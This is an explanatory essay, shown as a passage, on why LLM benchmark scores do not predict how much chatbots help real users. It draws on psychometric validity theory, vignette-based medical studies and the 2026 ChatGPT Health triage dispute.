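# Why benchmark scores do not predict how much AI models help real users

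## Benchmarks, written cases and real users

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply to what a person types. Researchers and companies compare them mostly by setting them examination questions, and the models now score very high on many of these examinations. A high score does not show that a person who consults the model will end up better informed or make a better decision. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Oxford in which people who consulted a chatbot about a medical case did no better than people who looked for answers in their usual way.

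### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, add that a research community must adopt the set as its common standard. The scoring rule, or metric, marks each answer as a success or a failure and combines the marks into one number for the whole set.

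GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, is a simple example. The evaluator gives the model the full text of each problem and compares the number it answers with the one in the answer key. Only a match earns a point, so a model that matches the key on 870 problems out of 1,000 scores 87%. Multiple-choice benchmarks restrict the form of the answer more. MMLU, which covers 57 subjects and which the large developers have routinely reported for their models, supplies the possible answers with each question. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) point out in *ChatBench* that evaluators often allow the model to reply with only a single option.

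The history of benchmarking explains much of its appeal. Raji and colleagues trace it to the 1960s, when computer buyers ran the same program on several machines to decide which to buy. In the 1980s DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, sponsored similar tests of speech recognition and machine translation, with public data, competing teams and a referee who scored the entries. Researchers who had been getting new results about twice a year could now check an idea every hour. That speed depends on not having to recruit, pay or instruct anyone, so the absence of users is close to being part of the design.

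In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from conference papers published between 2018 and 2024. About 81% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching against an answer key, and 38% drew questions from human exams or other existing material. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query for someone who has described what they want to find.

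A score on grade-school mathematics problems is good evidence of how well a model solves such problems, but people read more into it. Researchers mostly report benchmark results as though they were capabilities, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), so a high score on a set of mathematics problems becomes "mathematical reasoning". Claiming that the model will help somebody with their mathematics goes a step further.

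### Written cases in medicine

Most of the evidence on that further step comes from medical advice, partly because so many people already ask chatbots for it. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found in a June 2026 survey that 34% of US adults use chatbots for health. The other reasons are that doctors can often agree on a right answer and that medicine has a long tradition of testing judgement with written cases. *Vignette studies of medical choice and judgement* (Bachmann, Mühleisen and colleagues, 2008) traces that tradition to methods from mathematical psychology.

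Such a written case is a vignette, a short description, usually by an expert, that contains the facts a reader needs to answer. *Methods to improve quality performance at scale in lower- and middle-income countries* quotes a 1978 definition by Alexander and Becker, which says that a vignette contains precise references to the factors thought to matter most for the decision. The writer has therefore already separated the relevant facts from the irrelevant ones, or has at least made sure that all the relevant facts are there.

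Medicine uses vignettes partly because they give every doctor the same case. Real patients differ, so comparing two doctors' results also compares their patients. Rousseau, Rozenberg and Ravaud (2015), in *Assessing Complex Emergency Management with Clinical Case-Vignettes*, note that vignettes cost far less than sending in actors or auditing a clinic. Vignettes also let researchers control the mix of cases and include illnesses too rare to wait for. Malhotra and Wig (2004), in *Standardized "Malhotra-Wig Vignettes" for Research in India*, add that researchers can question many people at once, change several details of a case, and avoid the ethical dilemmas of observing real care.

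Rousseau and colleagues also checked whether doctors' answers to vignettes match what they do in practice. They turned hospital files on severe bleeding after childbirth into vignettes and gave each of 30 French obstetricians four of them, two from the obstetrician's own past cases and two from colleagues' cases, without revealing where they came from. The final treatment the obstetricians chose matched the one they had actually given in 82% of their own cases. For colleagues' cases, their choice matched the recorded treatment only 48% of the time, so the higher agreement reflects personal habits of practice and not just an obvious answer. This is reasonably good support for the method, though the study was small and covered only one kind of emergency. In five cases, the obstetrician had removed the uterus at once in reality but tried something else first in the vignette. Rousseau and colleagues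 say the main limitation of vignettes is that they lack the urgency and stress of a real emergency.

However, *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality* cites growing evidence that doctors do less with real patients than they say they would do in a hypothetical case. If so, such vignettes are a sound measure of what doctors know but a much weaker measure of what they do. This distinction predates chatbots by decades and applies to them almost unchanged.

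Writing a vignette with a defensible answer takes a lot of work, as the Oxford experiment shows. The researchers drafted ten everyday cases from summaries by the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which issues clinical guidance. Three doctors revised each case until they agreed that a trained professional would see one clearly best course of action on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and the researchers merged the lists into an answer key. The cases address the reader as "you" and include irrelevant details of lifestyle and medical history, so that participants have to pick out what matters, as real patients would.

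Researchers can use a vignette like this in two ways. They can paste the whole text into a model and ask for the answer, which makes it a benchmark question. Or they can give the text to a person and ask them to imagine being the patient and consult the model in their own words.

### Three accuracies and one difference

Measuring these two uses, and a group of people without the model, gives three figures. Chang and colleagues collected all three for the same 396 questions and called them "AI-alone", "user-alone" and "user-AI". The table defines them and illustrates each with an invented value for a medical chatbot.

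| Quantity | What it measures | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Model-alone accuracy | How often the model is right when it gets the whole task directly | 95% |
| Unassisted accuracy | How often people are right without the model, using whatever else they normally would | 50% |
| Assisted accuracy | How often people are right after using the model | 50% |
| Gain from assistance | Assisted accuracy minus unassisted accuracy | 0 points |

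The 45-point gap between the top two rows (95 and 50) would equal the gain from using the chatbot if every user ended up with exactly the answer the model gives to the full written case. Suppose instead that 100 people use the chatbot. Thirty of them leave out something important, and the right answer never comes up in their conversations. The other 70 see the right answer, usually next to one or two wrong suggestions, and 43 of them pick it. Of the 30 who never saw it, 7 work it out from their own knowledge. In total, 50 of the 100 people get the right answer, the same as without the chatbot.

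If 38 people pick the right suggestion instead of 43, assisted accuracy falls to 45% and the gain is minus 5 points. The model has not changed, and it is still right 95% of the time when given the full case.

The gain can be negative even though nobody has to follow a chatbot's advice. Some people would have been right on their own, but a plausible wrong suggestion can change their minds, or time spent with the chatbot can replace a search that would have worked. The gain is the share of people whom the model moves from wrong to right, minus the share whom it moves from right to wrong. A gain of zero can therefore mean that the model changes nothing, or that it corrects 15 people in every 100 and misleads another 15. To distinguish these cases, a study needs each person's answer before and after using the model. Chang and colleagues recorded both for some of their participants by having them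 attempt the question alone first.

The gain also depends on what people without the model can use. In the Oxford experiment, the comparison group could use any source they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, often the National Health Service's. In the study by Chang and colleagues, people without the model worked on their own, and the researchers took steps to discourage outside tools. For the same accuracy with the model, the gain will usually be larger when the comparison group works unaided. Comparing the model with people's usual sources is a better test of what a chatbot adds to their lives, since almost everyone who owns a phone has other sources available.

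### What a user adds

The invented numbers put the losses in two places, but a real user has more to do than that. Take a woman whose calf has swollen after a long flight and who has since become short of breath. The combination suggests a blood clot that has travelled to the lungs, which is an emergency. A vignette would contain the flight, the swelling and the breathlessness. With a person in between, the following has to happen as well:

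1. She decides what to say. She may type only that her leg hurts, because she has no reason to connect it with her breathing. Chang and colleagues note that users phrase the same request differently and leave out facts that a benchmark question would include. Doctors deal with this by interviewing the patient; a model has to ask, and she has to answer.
2. She reads the reply. It may be long, use terms she half understands, or put the urgent sentence in the fourth paragraph. She may write back, in which case the exchange runs over several turns and each reply depends on the ones before.
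3. She chooses among the suggestions. If the reply mentions a pulled muscle, a clot and poor circulation, the right answer is on her screen, but it is she who has to settle on it.
4. She acts, or does not. A correct belief about a clot does her no good if she waits until Monday. People do act on what chatbots tell them: in a 2026 survey by Gallup, 14% of Americans who had recently used AI for health information said that it had led them to skip a visit to a doctor or other provider in the previous 30 days.

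A benchmark score doesn't measure how users write their queries or what they do with the answers. The benchmark supplies a finished question, and its scoring rule treats the model's output as the final decision. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) sorts the differences between benchmarks and real use by what it would take to test them. The text of conversations shows who writes the query and whether the exchange runs to one turn or several, so a better benchmark could in principle imitate both. Who makes the decision, and whether the measured outcome is the one that matters, depend on human behaviour outside that text. The paper argues that researchers must observe people to test these two differences, however much the benchmark questions improve.

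### Competence and help

Raman and colleagues still call benchmarks necessary, and that seems right. A model that cannot recognise a clot from a full description is unlikely to recognise one from half a description, and it is better to find this out before anyone relies on it. High accuracy when a model is tested alone is evidence of competence. People can doubt that chatbots help the public and still accept that the models have medical knowledge. The models in the Oxford experiment plainly had a good deal of it.

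The dispute is over whether a model's benchmark score shows that people who use the model will do better than they otherwise would. A score can be accurate and still not show this. This is a question of construct validity, meaning whether a score reflects the quality it is said to measure. Here that quality is helpfulness, and the most direct measure of it is how much better people do with the model than without it.

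The inference from score to gain has a stronger and a weaker form. The stronger form is that a score above some level, such as a pass in a medical licensing examination, means the gain will be positive. The weaker form is only that, of two models, the one with the higher score will help people more, whatever the size of the gain. The weaker form would be enough for a hospital that has already decided to offer a chatbot and only has to pick one, but not for a hospital deciding whether to offer one at all. Both forms are claims about particular people and tasks, and about what those people would otherwise have done. Researchers can test either by measuring the gain and comparing it with the score.

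## What psychology means by a valid test

Psychologists have argued for about a century over what makes a test valid, and most of that argument also applies to benchmarks. *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) quotes the American testing standards, which define validity as "the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for a proposed use. By that definition, nobody can judge whether a medical benchmark is valid until someone has said what its score means and how they will use it. Researchers still rely on the older ideas behind this definition when they design studies.

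### Predicting a criterion

In the simplest view, a test is valid if its scores predict something the tester cares about, called the criterion. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the procedure. The researcher gives people the test, measures the criterion separately for the same people, and computes the correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that is 0 when the two have no linear relation. If the criterion comes later, as university grades come after an entrance exam, psychologists call this predictive validity. The test's content need not matter. A test of arranging blocks may predict something an employer cares about, even if the employer does not care about arranging blocks. *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* cites the broadest version of this view, the psychologist J. P. Guilford's 1946 claim that a test is valid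 for anything it correlates with.

A multiple-choice benchmark could be valid in this sense, despite its artificial format, if its scores predicted how much chatbots help people. The correlation would have to hold across models, because the benchmark ranks models. To test for it, a researcher would need several models, each with a benchmark score and a measurement of how much people gained from its assistance. An experiment with three models supplies only three data points, which is very little to base a correlation on.

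Even a perfect correlation between benchmark scores and users' gains would support only the claim that higher-scoring models help people more than lower-scoring ones. Suppose five models score 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95%, and the average gains from using them are −6, −4, −2, 0 and 1 points. The correlation is exactly 1, yet only the top model leaves its users better off.

Choosing the criterion is harder than computing the correlation. If a parent asks a chatbot about a feverish child, a researcher could record whether the parent chose the right course of action (such as self-care, a GP visit or an ambulance), whether a doctor approved of the conversation, whether the parent was satisfied, or whether the child recovered. These measures can easily give different results. Most feverish children recover whatever their parents do, so recovery is weak evidence that the advice was good, even though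 it is the outcome everyone wants.

Cronbach and Meehl give an example of a criterion that is no better than the test it is used to check. A psychologist wants to know whether patients who count the dots in a certain drawing are compulsively rigid, and compares the test with psychiatrists' ratings. One psychiatrist has rated an easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, so it is arbitrary to assume the rating is correct and judge the test by it. Checking the rating against a better standard, and that standard against another, leads to what they quote as "infinite frustration".

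A poor criterion can still be a useful start. People first trusted thermometers because the mercury rose when things felt hot. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch, and physicists stopped using touch as the standard. Tests of AI may also start with a poor criterion and later replace it with a better one. An experiment that compares people's choices with an answer key written by doctors has a fallible criterion, but it comes much closer to measuring how much a model helps users than the share of multiple-choice questions the model gets right.

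### Constructs and their rivals

Cronbach and Meehl were mainly interested in qualities that have no adequate criterion, such as anxiety or intelligence. They called such a quality a construct, an attribute that researchers postulate to explain what people do on the test and elsewhere.

In Cronbach and Meehl's example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but someone who says the test measures proneness to anxiety has to address rival explanations, such as academic ambition. The researcher therefore collects more data and finds that the scores also correlate 0.45 with how tense fraternity brothers judge the student to be, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. The scores have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which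 makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Cronbach and Meehl call the expected relations around a construct its nomological network, and evidence for one part of the network lends some support to the rest. They write that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences," so the same test can support one inference and fail another.

The network behind a medical benchmark is seldom written down, but it must look something like this: models that know more medicine give better advice, users understand and believe the advice, and they make better decisions as a result. That network predicts a positive gain. In the Oxford experiment, people who consulted a chatbot did no better than people who used their usual sources, so the prediction failed there. Cronbach and Meehl list three possible explanations for such a failure:

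- The test does not measure the construct. The models might have less medical knowledge than their scores suggest.
- The theory is wrong. The models might have the knowledge, but knowledge might not turn into help.
- The experiment was a poor test. Participants only imagined being ill, and people with real symptoms might describe them better.

The models answered the full written cases well, so a lack of knowledge is probably not the explanation. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether the theory or the experiment is at fault, and more experiments of different kinds can settle that. In the meantime, Cronbach and Meehl say that a test's developers may keep trusting it after a bad result and look for a better theory, but that its users should stop relying on it if the evidence is essentially negative.

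Cronbach and Meehl also show how to put rough limits on validity. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge. Then at least 16% of the reliable variation in creativity scores (0.40 squared) comes from something other than creativity, so creativity accounts for at most 84%. If the test also correlates 0.60 with success at a practical puzzle that calls for creativity, a tentative lower limit is 36% (0.60 squared). More studies would narrow the range. Researchers could set similar limits for a benchmark if they had measured users' gains from enough models.

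### Agreement between different methods

Scores on two tests can correlate because the tests measure the same trait or because they use the same method. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposes a way to distinguish these causes. The researcher measures several traits, each by several methods, and puts all the correlations in one table. Measures of the same trait should correlate even when the methods differ, which is convergent evidence. They should also correlate more strongly than measures of different traits do, even when those different traits are measured by the same method, which is discriminant evidence. Campbell and Fiske found that much of the literature lacked discriminant evidence.

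One of their examples comes from a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of a child's courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of the child's honesty, but only 0.13 with the child's courtesy as measured by a word-association test. The ratings apparently reflected something general about being rated by classmates, perhaps popularity, much more than courtesy. A researcher who had only the ratings would have seen strong correlations and might not have noticed the problem.

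The same can happen with benchmarks. Suppose that, across fifty models, scores on medical multiple-choice questions correlate 0.85 with scores on legal multiple-choice questions, but 0.30 with how much people gain from consulting the same models about an illness. The medical benchmark would then measure general ability, or skill at multiple-choice questions, better than it measures how much a model helps people with an illness.

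Campbell and Fiske treat reliability and validity as regions of one scale, which runs from agreement between very similar methods (reliability) to agreement between very different methods (validity). If ten medical benchmarks all give a complete question directly to the model, their methods are similar in this way even if their subject matter varies. Agreement among them is therefore mostly evidence of reliability.

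### Meaning, use and consequences

By the 1970s psychologists had several kinds of validity, and a test developer could pick whichever was easiest to show. Samuel Messick, who worked at the Educational Testing Service, an American exam developer, spent much of his career arguing that there is only one kind. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1994) calls the division into content, criterion and construct validity "fragmented and incomplete". He treats expert judgement of the questions, correlations with a criterion and experiments as evidence for a single conclusion about what the scores mean and whether they justify an action. In *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, Messick (1990) adds that validity is "a matter of degree, not all or none".

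Messick groups the faults a test can have into two kinds. A test underrepresents its construct when it leaves out part of what it should measure. Its scores contain irrelevant variation when something else raises or lowers them. A medical benchmark has both kinds of fault when it is used to measure helpfulness. It leaves out how people describe their symptoms and what they do with the reply. Its scores also rise if the questions were in the model's training data, and fall if the model gives the right answer in a format that the scoring program cannot read.

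The controversial part of Messick's view is that the consequences of using a test count as evidence about its validity. A school-readiness test shows why. Suppose the test identifies children who would struggle in their first year, and schools respond by holding those children back. Even if the scores predict this accurately, schools still need evidence that low-scoring children do better after waiting a year than they would have done without waiting. This is the same comparison as the gain from assistance.

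Some theorists think Messick made "validity" cover too much. Cizek argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that what a score means and whether people should use it are incompatible concerns that need different kinds of support. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden go further in *The Concept of Validity* (2004), arguing that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this view, validity is a property of the test and does not depend on how people interpret the scores or on the consequences of using them.

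This definition is attractive. It avoids Guilford's problem, because a test can correlate with many things that play no part in producing its scores. It also lets a critic of benchmarks concede that if differences in medical knowledge cause differences in scores, the benchmark is a valid measure of medical knowledge without meeting any further condition.

The usual reply is that the causes of a score depend on who takes the test. Differences between children's scores on arithmetic problems come largely from differences in arithmetic skill. Differences between models' scores on the same problems may come partly from how many of the problems were in the training data. So a claim that a test is valid has to specify for whom. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, makes the same point about questionnaires written for people, arguing that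 what a score could mean changes with the respondent. The review also uses Borsboom's condition that the attribute being measured must exist. A model can endorse the sentence "I worry about the future" without having any anxiety for the answer to measure.

Borsboom's and Messick's definitions of validity lead to nearly the same conclusion about helpfulness. How much a model helps depends partly on its users, but no user takes part in a benchmark, so what users do can't cause differences in the score. The benchmark therefore measures at most one ingredient of helpfulness by Borsboom's definition, and underrepresents the construct by Messick's. Under either definition, someone still has to find out whether that ingredient is enough.

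### Other people and other situations

A different tradition starts from experiments. Donald Campbell, later with Thomas Cook and William Shadish, asked what researchers can conclude from a study of cause and effect. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment caused the difference within the study. External validity concerns whether the effect would hold for other people, settings, treatments and outcomes. The gain from assistance is one such effect. An experiment can measure it soundly for paid volunteers with one chatbot in one year without showing whether it would hold for frightened patients or a newer model. Lin notes that "construct validity" has a narrower meaning in this tradition, as one of four parallel types of validity, which causes some confusion between psychologists and experimenters.

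Researchers concerned with external validity usually focus on recruiting a varied sample of people. The psychologist Egon Brunswik thought they should sample situations just as carefully. To draw a conclusion about how people judge distances in daily life, an experimenter should sample the occasions on which people judge distances, as they would sample participants from a population. Brunswik called this representative design. In one study, he had a student interrupted at irregular times during her ordinary day and asked to estimate the sizes of whatever she was looking at.

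The usual alternative is to construct situations that isolate one factor, but Brunswik objected that this breaks up relations that exist in the world. Among real patients, a swollen calf goes with a clot in some cases and a strain in many others. The writer of a vignette about a clot chooses which details accompany the swelling, so a set of vignettes can teach or reward a much stronger or weaker connection than the real one.

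Brunswik called the strength of such a connection ecological validity, meaning how well a cue that a person can perceive indicates something they cannot perceive directly. The swollen calf has some ecological validity as a sign of a clot. Later psychologists used the phrase for the realism of an experiment, and AI researchers have adopted that meaning. Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks uses it for a test's relevance to real-world settings, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* uses it for how closely tasks resemble real scenarios.

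The change of meaning matters because realism is easier to achieve than representativeness. Ten vignettes about medical emergencies could each seem realistic to a doctor and together still misrepresent what people ask chatbots, if most people ask about rashes, test results and side effects. To be representative, a benchmark needs a list or record of real questions and a rule for drawing from it, which few have. About 12% of the benchmarks in the review took all their items from whatever datasets were readily available, and another 27% did so in part. Only 17% used any random sampling. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from a mathematics competition where calculators are forbidden. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so the scores do not predict how well a model calculates with harder ones.

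### From a licensing exam to advice for the public

Messick's account is thorough but gives a researcher little idea of where to start. Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, proposed a more practical method from 1992 onwards. The researcher writes out the argument that leads from answers on a test to the decision someone wants to take, then checks each step. The argument has four inferences, called scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision, and it fails if any one of them fails.

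Take the argument that a model passes the questions of a medical licensing exam, so it can safely advise the public.

**Scoring** is the step from an answer to a mark. It assumes that the answer key is right and that the scoring rule rewards the right things. This is usually the strongest step for multiple-choice questions, though keys contain errors and a program may misread a correct answer.

**Generalisation** is the inference from a model's score on these questions to the score it would get on all questions of the same kind. It fails if the questions are unrepresentative, if the model has memorised some of them, or if small changes in wording alter its answers. Lin reports that trivial changes to a prompt's format, such as extra spaces or different punctuation, have moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That is an extreme figure from particular models and tasks, and newer models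 may well be steadier, but evaluators have to check. They can also write new questions to the same specification. When researchers did this for GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, scores dropped significantly, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign that some models had seen the originals.

**Extrapolation** is the step from exam performance to real-life performance. *Validation of educational assessments*, a guide for medical educators, describes it as the assumption that the score "reflects meaningful performance in a real life setting". For the chatbot, this means assuming that the model's accuracy is not lost at any step a user adds, from deciding what to mention to acting on the reply. The exam does not test these steps.

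**Decision** is the step from how the model would perform to what someone should do about it. It depends on what people would do otherwise and on how bad the errors are. Telling one person in a thousand to sleep off a heart attack will barely lower a chatbot's average score, but a conclusion that people can use the chatbot safely has to account for that error. The same performance can justify different decisions. A district with no doctor might reasonably offer a chatbot that a hospital with a staffed telephone line would reject.

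Adding ten thousand questions to the exam strengthens the generalisation step of the argument but not the extrapolation step, which is why ever larger benchmarks have done so little to settle whether chatbots help. The table shows which steps several other kinds of evidence test.

| Evidence | Steps it tests |
|---|---|
| Written cases given directly to a model | Scoring and generalisation, and extrapolation to the extent that the cases resemble what people type |
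| Randomised experiments with people seeking medical advice | Extrapolation from the model's answers to users' decisions |
| Exam questions answered with and without a user | Extrapolation to users, with the content of the questions held constant |
| Conversation records | Where extrapolation breaks down |
| Simulated users and patient actors | Extrapolation, if the stand-ins behave as real users do |
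| Trials in clinics, laboratories and classrooms | Extrapolation to real settings, and part of the decision |
| Users' ratings and votes | Extrapolation, if people are more satisfied when they have been helped more |

### Why the exam can work for doctors

Regulators already accept this argument for people. They let those who pass a written medical licensing exam advise the public, even though the exam involves no patients. Anyone who rejects the argument for a model because its test involves no patients has to explain why it still holds for a doctor.

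The exam was never meant to support the conclusion on its own. A candidate for a medical licence has normally spent years in medical school and has examined real patients while senior doctors watched. New doctors then work under supervision, and they can lose their licence if they do harm. All this gives regulators direct evidence about whether the candidate can take a history, notice that a patient is holding something back, and explain a treatment, so the exam only has to check that the candidate knows enough medicine.

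A medical graduate's exam score is probably also some indirect evidence of skills the exam doesn't measure. Graduates gain knowledge and skill with patients through the same training, so those who know a lot have usually also seen many patients. A model acquires most of its medical knowledge from text, so the same connection may not hold. Developers do train models to hold conversations, which may teach them some of what students learn on the wards. Evidence of those skills would have to come from the conversations, because the exam score would be the same without them.

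Cronbach and Meehl describe a related way to check a test, which they take from the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the test score, the test remains a good measure of intellectual ability, but if only the score improves, the test is a poor measure. The equivalent for a model would be to train it on exam-style questions and see whether the people who consult it also make better decisions.

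A doctor also examines the patient, orders tests and often carries out the treatment, while a chatbot leaves nearly all of that to the user. Even a model that matched a doctor in knowledge and manner would therefore depend more than the doctor does on what the user does next.

### How AI researchers took up the idea

In 2021, Raji and colleagues criticized AI researchers for treating narrow benchmarks as measures of general ability. The same year, Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought measurement theory into the debate about fairness in computing. They argued that many systems claim to measure qualities nobody can observe directly, such as a defendant's risk of reoffending, and that harm often arises because the data used to represent a quality don't match it. Wallach and colleagues extended the argument to generative AI in 2024. They described evaluation as a social-science measurement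 problem and said researchers should define a concept before choosing tasks to measure it. In 2025, Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues proposed a framework for starting with the claim someone wants to make and then identifying the evidence that would support it, much as Kane does.

In their November 2025 review, Bean and colleagues examined how closely benchmark designers follow such advice. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and used a keyword search to narrow these to 2,189. A language model then screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, and 29 experts read the remaining 522 and kept 445. For each paper, they recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks and scoring rule, and what its designers concluded.

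About 78% of the papers defined the quality they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were for concepts whose meaning researchers dispute, such as harmlessness. Only 53% gave any evidence that their benchmark was a valid measure, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. About 31% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. This figure is the most relevant to extrapolation, though a more realistic setting need not include a user.

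These percentages are approximate. Most papers had a single main reviewer, and when two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement beyond chance was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper. It is still strong evidence of a habit, because even an approximate count shows that about half of the designers gave no reason to believe their test measures what they say it does. Bean and colleagues respond with a checklist, and others have proposed standard documentation such as BenchmarkCards. Bean and colleagues also make a sound but modest claim about GSM8K. They consider it a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but think scores have probably risen over time partly because the questions appeared in models' training data. They also say that an error analysis would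 have made the benchmark more useful, and they ask for more clarity when people use the results to make claims about logical reasoning.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis from Oxford, tries to replace such judgements with statistics. It starts from the latent factor model, which psychologists use to study intelligence and personality. The model assumes that a few hidden capabilities produce the scores on many tests:

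x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of scores that one AI model gets, f is the list of its hidden capabilities, L is how strongly each test depends on each capability, and e is error. In this algebraic form, Campbell and Fiske's requirement is that tests of the same capability should depend on it heavily and tests of other things should not.

The thesis applied this to 4,395 models and 19 sets of reasoning tasks. Without accounting for model size, the analysis found one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. An earlier study had found a similar factor and called it "Artificial General Ability". According to the thesis, the factor largely reflects model size, since bigger models do better at nearly everything. When the analysis accounted for size separately, the dominant factor split into more even ones, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%. The thesis interprets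 these as simple counting and parsing, reasoning that takes some understanding of meaning, and keeping track of information over several steps.

The split is useful because it shows how easily correlated benchmarks can appear to reveal a single ability. The new capabilities are less certain, since they were named only after the analysis showed which tasks went together. Cronbach and Meehl would want fresh data before trusting the labels. The new method predicted scores better than the main alternative on 12 of the 19 left-out tasks, but the average improvement could easily have been due to chance.

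The other limitation, which more data would not remove, is that all 19 sets of tasks put a question directly to the model in a similar format. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, they are close to a single method. Factor analysis can only find structure in the scores it is given, so if none of those scores comes from a model working with a person, no factor can represent how well the model works with people.

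### Is every benchmark invalid for something?

A defender of benchmarks might object that every test is invalid for some purpose. A thermometer can't measure blood pressure, and nobody considers that a flaw. If calling a benchmark invalid means only that it doesn't support some use, the criticism applies to every test and is uninformative.

Because validity belongs to an interpretation of a score, calling a benchmark valid or invalid without specifying the interpretation means almost nothing, and some criticism of benchmarks does little more than that. Critics make a substantive claim when they identify a use that people have in mind for the score and a step in the argument for that use that lacks support. For example, people want to know whether a chatbot will help them with an illness, and experiments can test whether performance on exam questions carries over to helping users. If the Oxford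 participants with a chatbot had done nearly as well as the model did alone, the exam score would look like a reasonable guide to the help people get, at least for cases of that kind.

The complaint has more force against critics who never stop objecting. They can reject an exam because it has no users, then an experiment because its users were not ill, then a trial because it took place in the wrong hospital. Cronbach and Meehl warned about this infinite frustration, and no evaluation could satisfy such a critic. A reasonable critic has to give some reason to think the missing element would change the result. There may be little reason to think a different hospital would, but there is good reason to think users would, since they decide what the model learns about the case and what happens after it answers.

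## Tests on written cases with no user present

The simplest way to test a medical chatbot is to give it a written case and compare its answer with a doctor's. This measures model-alone accuracy, and the result depends on how the tester words the case and what kind of answer the tester accepts. A written case supplies facts that a patient might leave out. Multiple-choice options make scoring easy, but they also give the model the possible answers, and the model gets no credit for asking a question or giving advice that depends on something the patient still has to check. A dispute in 2026 over OpenAI's consumer health product shows how much these choices can matter.

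### The ChatGPT Health dispute

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, began testing how urgently it told patients to seek care. They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood results. Three doctors gave each of the 60 vignettes a disposition on a four-point scale:

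- A: stay at home and watch for changes
- B: book an appointment in the next few weeks
- C: get medical attention within 24–48 hours
- D: go straight to an emergency department

For half of the vignettes, the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring answers. The researchers also varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient repeated a misleading remark, such as a friend's reassurance, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance. Each of these four factors had two options, so each of the 60 vignettes had 16 versions, which produced 960 responses in total.

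ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, instead of going to the emergency department, in 52% of the emergencies with a single accepted answer. It also recommended seeing a doctor in 65% of the cases where the patient could have stayed at home.

The 52% under-triage rate represents 33 errors in 64 responses to four vignettes, which describe an asthma attack and a case of diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin), each with and without test results. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. When the researchers added four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), ChatGPT Health gave the right answer in all 128 responses. Pooling the two groups would lower the under-triage rate to 17%. Both figures depend heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose, so neither is a good estimate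 of how often the product misses emergencies in general.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) used a prompt unlike anything a patient would write. According to the supplement, the prompt told the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to choose exactly one letter, even if it would normally ask clarifying questions.

Before publication, a reviewer for the journal objected to making the chatbot answer with a single letter and suggested letting it reply freely, then mapping its reply onto the scale. Ramaswamy and colleagues respond in the *Peer Review File* (2026) that single letters make the results reproducible and leave less room for interpretation. They accept that forced letters may suppress the hedged advice a chatbot would give, and list this as a limitation. They also argue that complete, well-organised cases are the easiest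 kind, so the chatbot is unlikely to do better with real users. The same reviewer noted that the 16 conditions barely changed most answers, so the 960 responses amount to far fewer independent tests.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the format matters. In the first experiment, released in March, five models assessed 17 new cases. They were right 63.6% of the time under the exam-style format and 70.1% when the message read like a patient's and they could answer in their own words. On the asthma case, one model chose the emergency department in 16% of its forced-choice answers and recommended it in 100% of its free-text answers.

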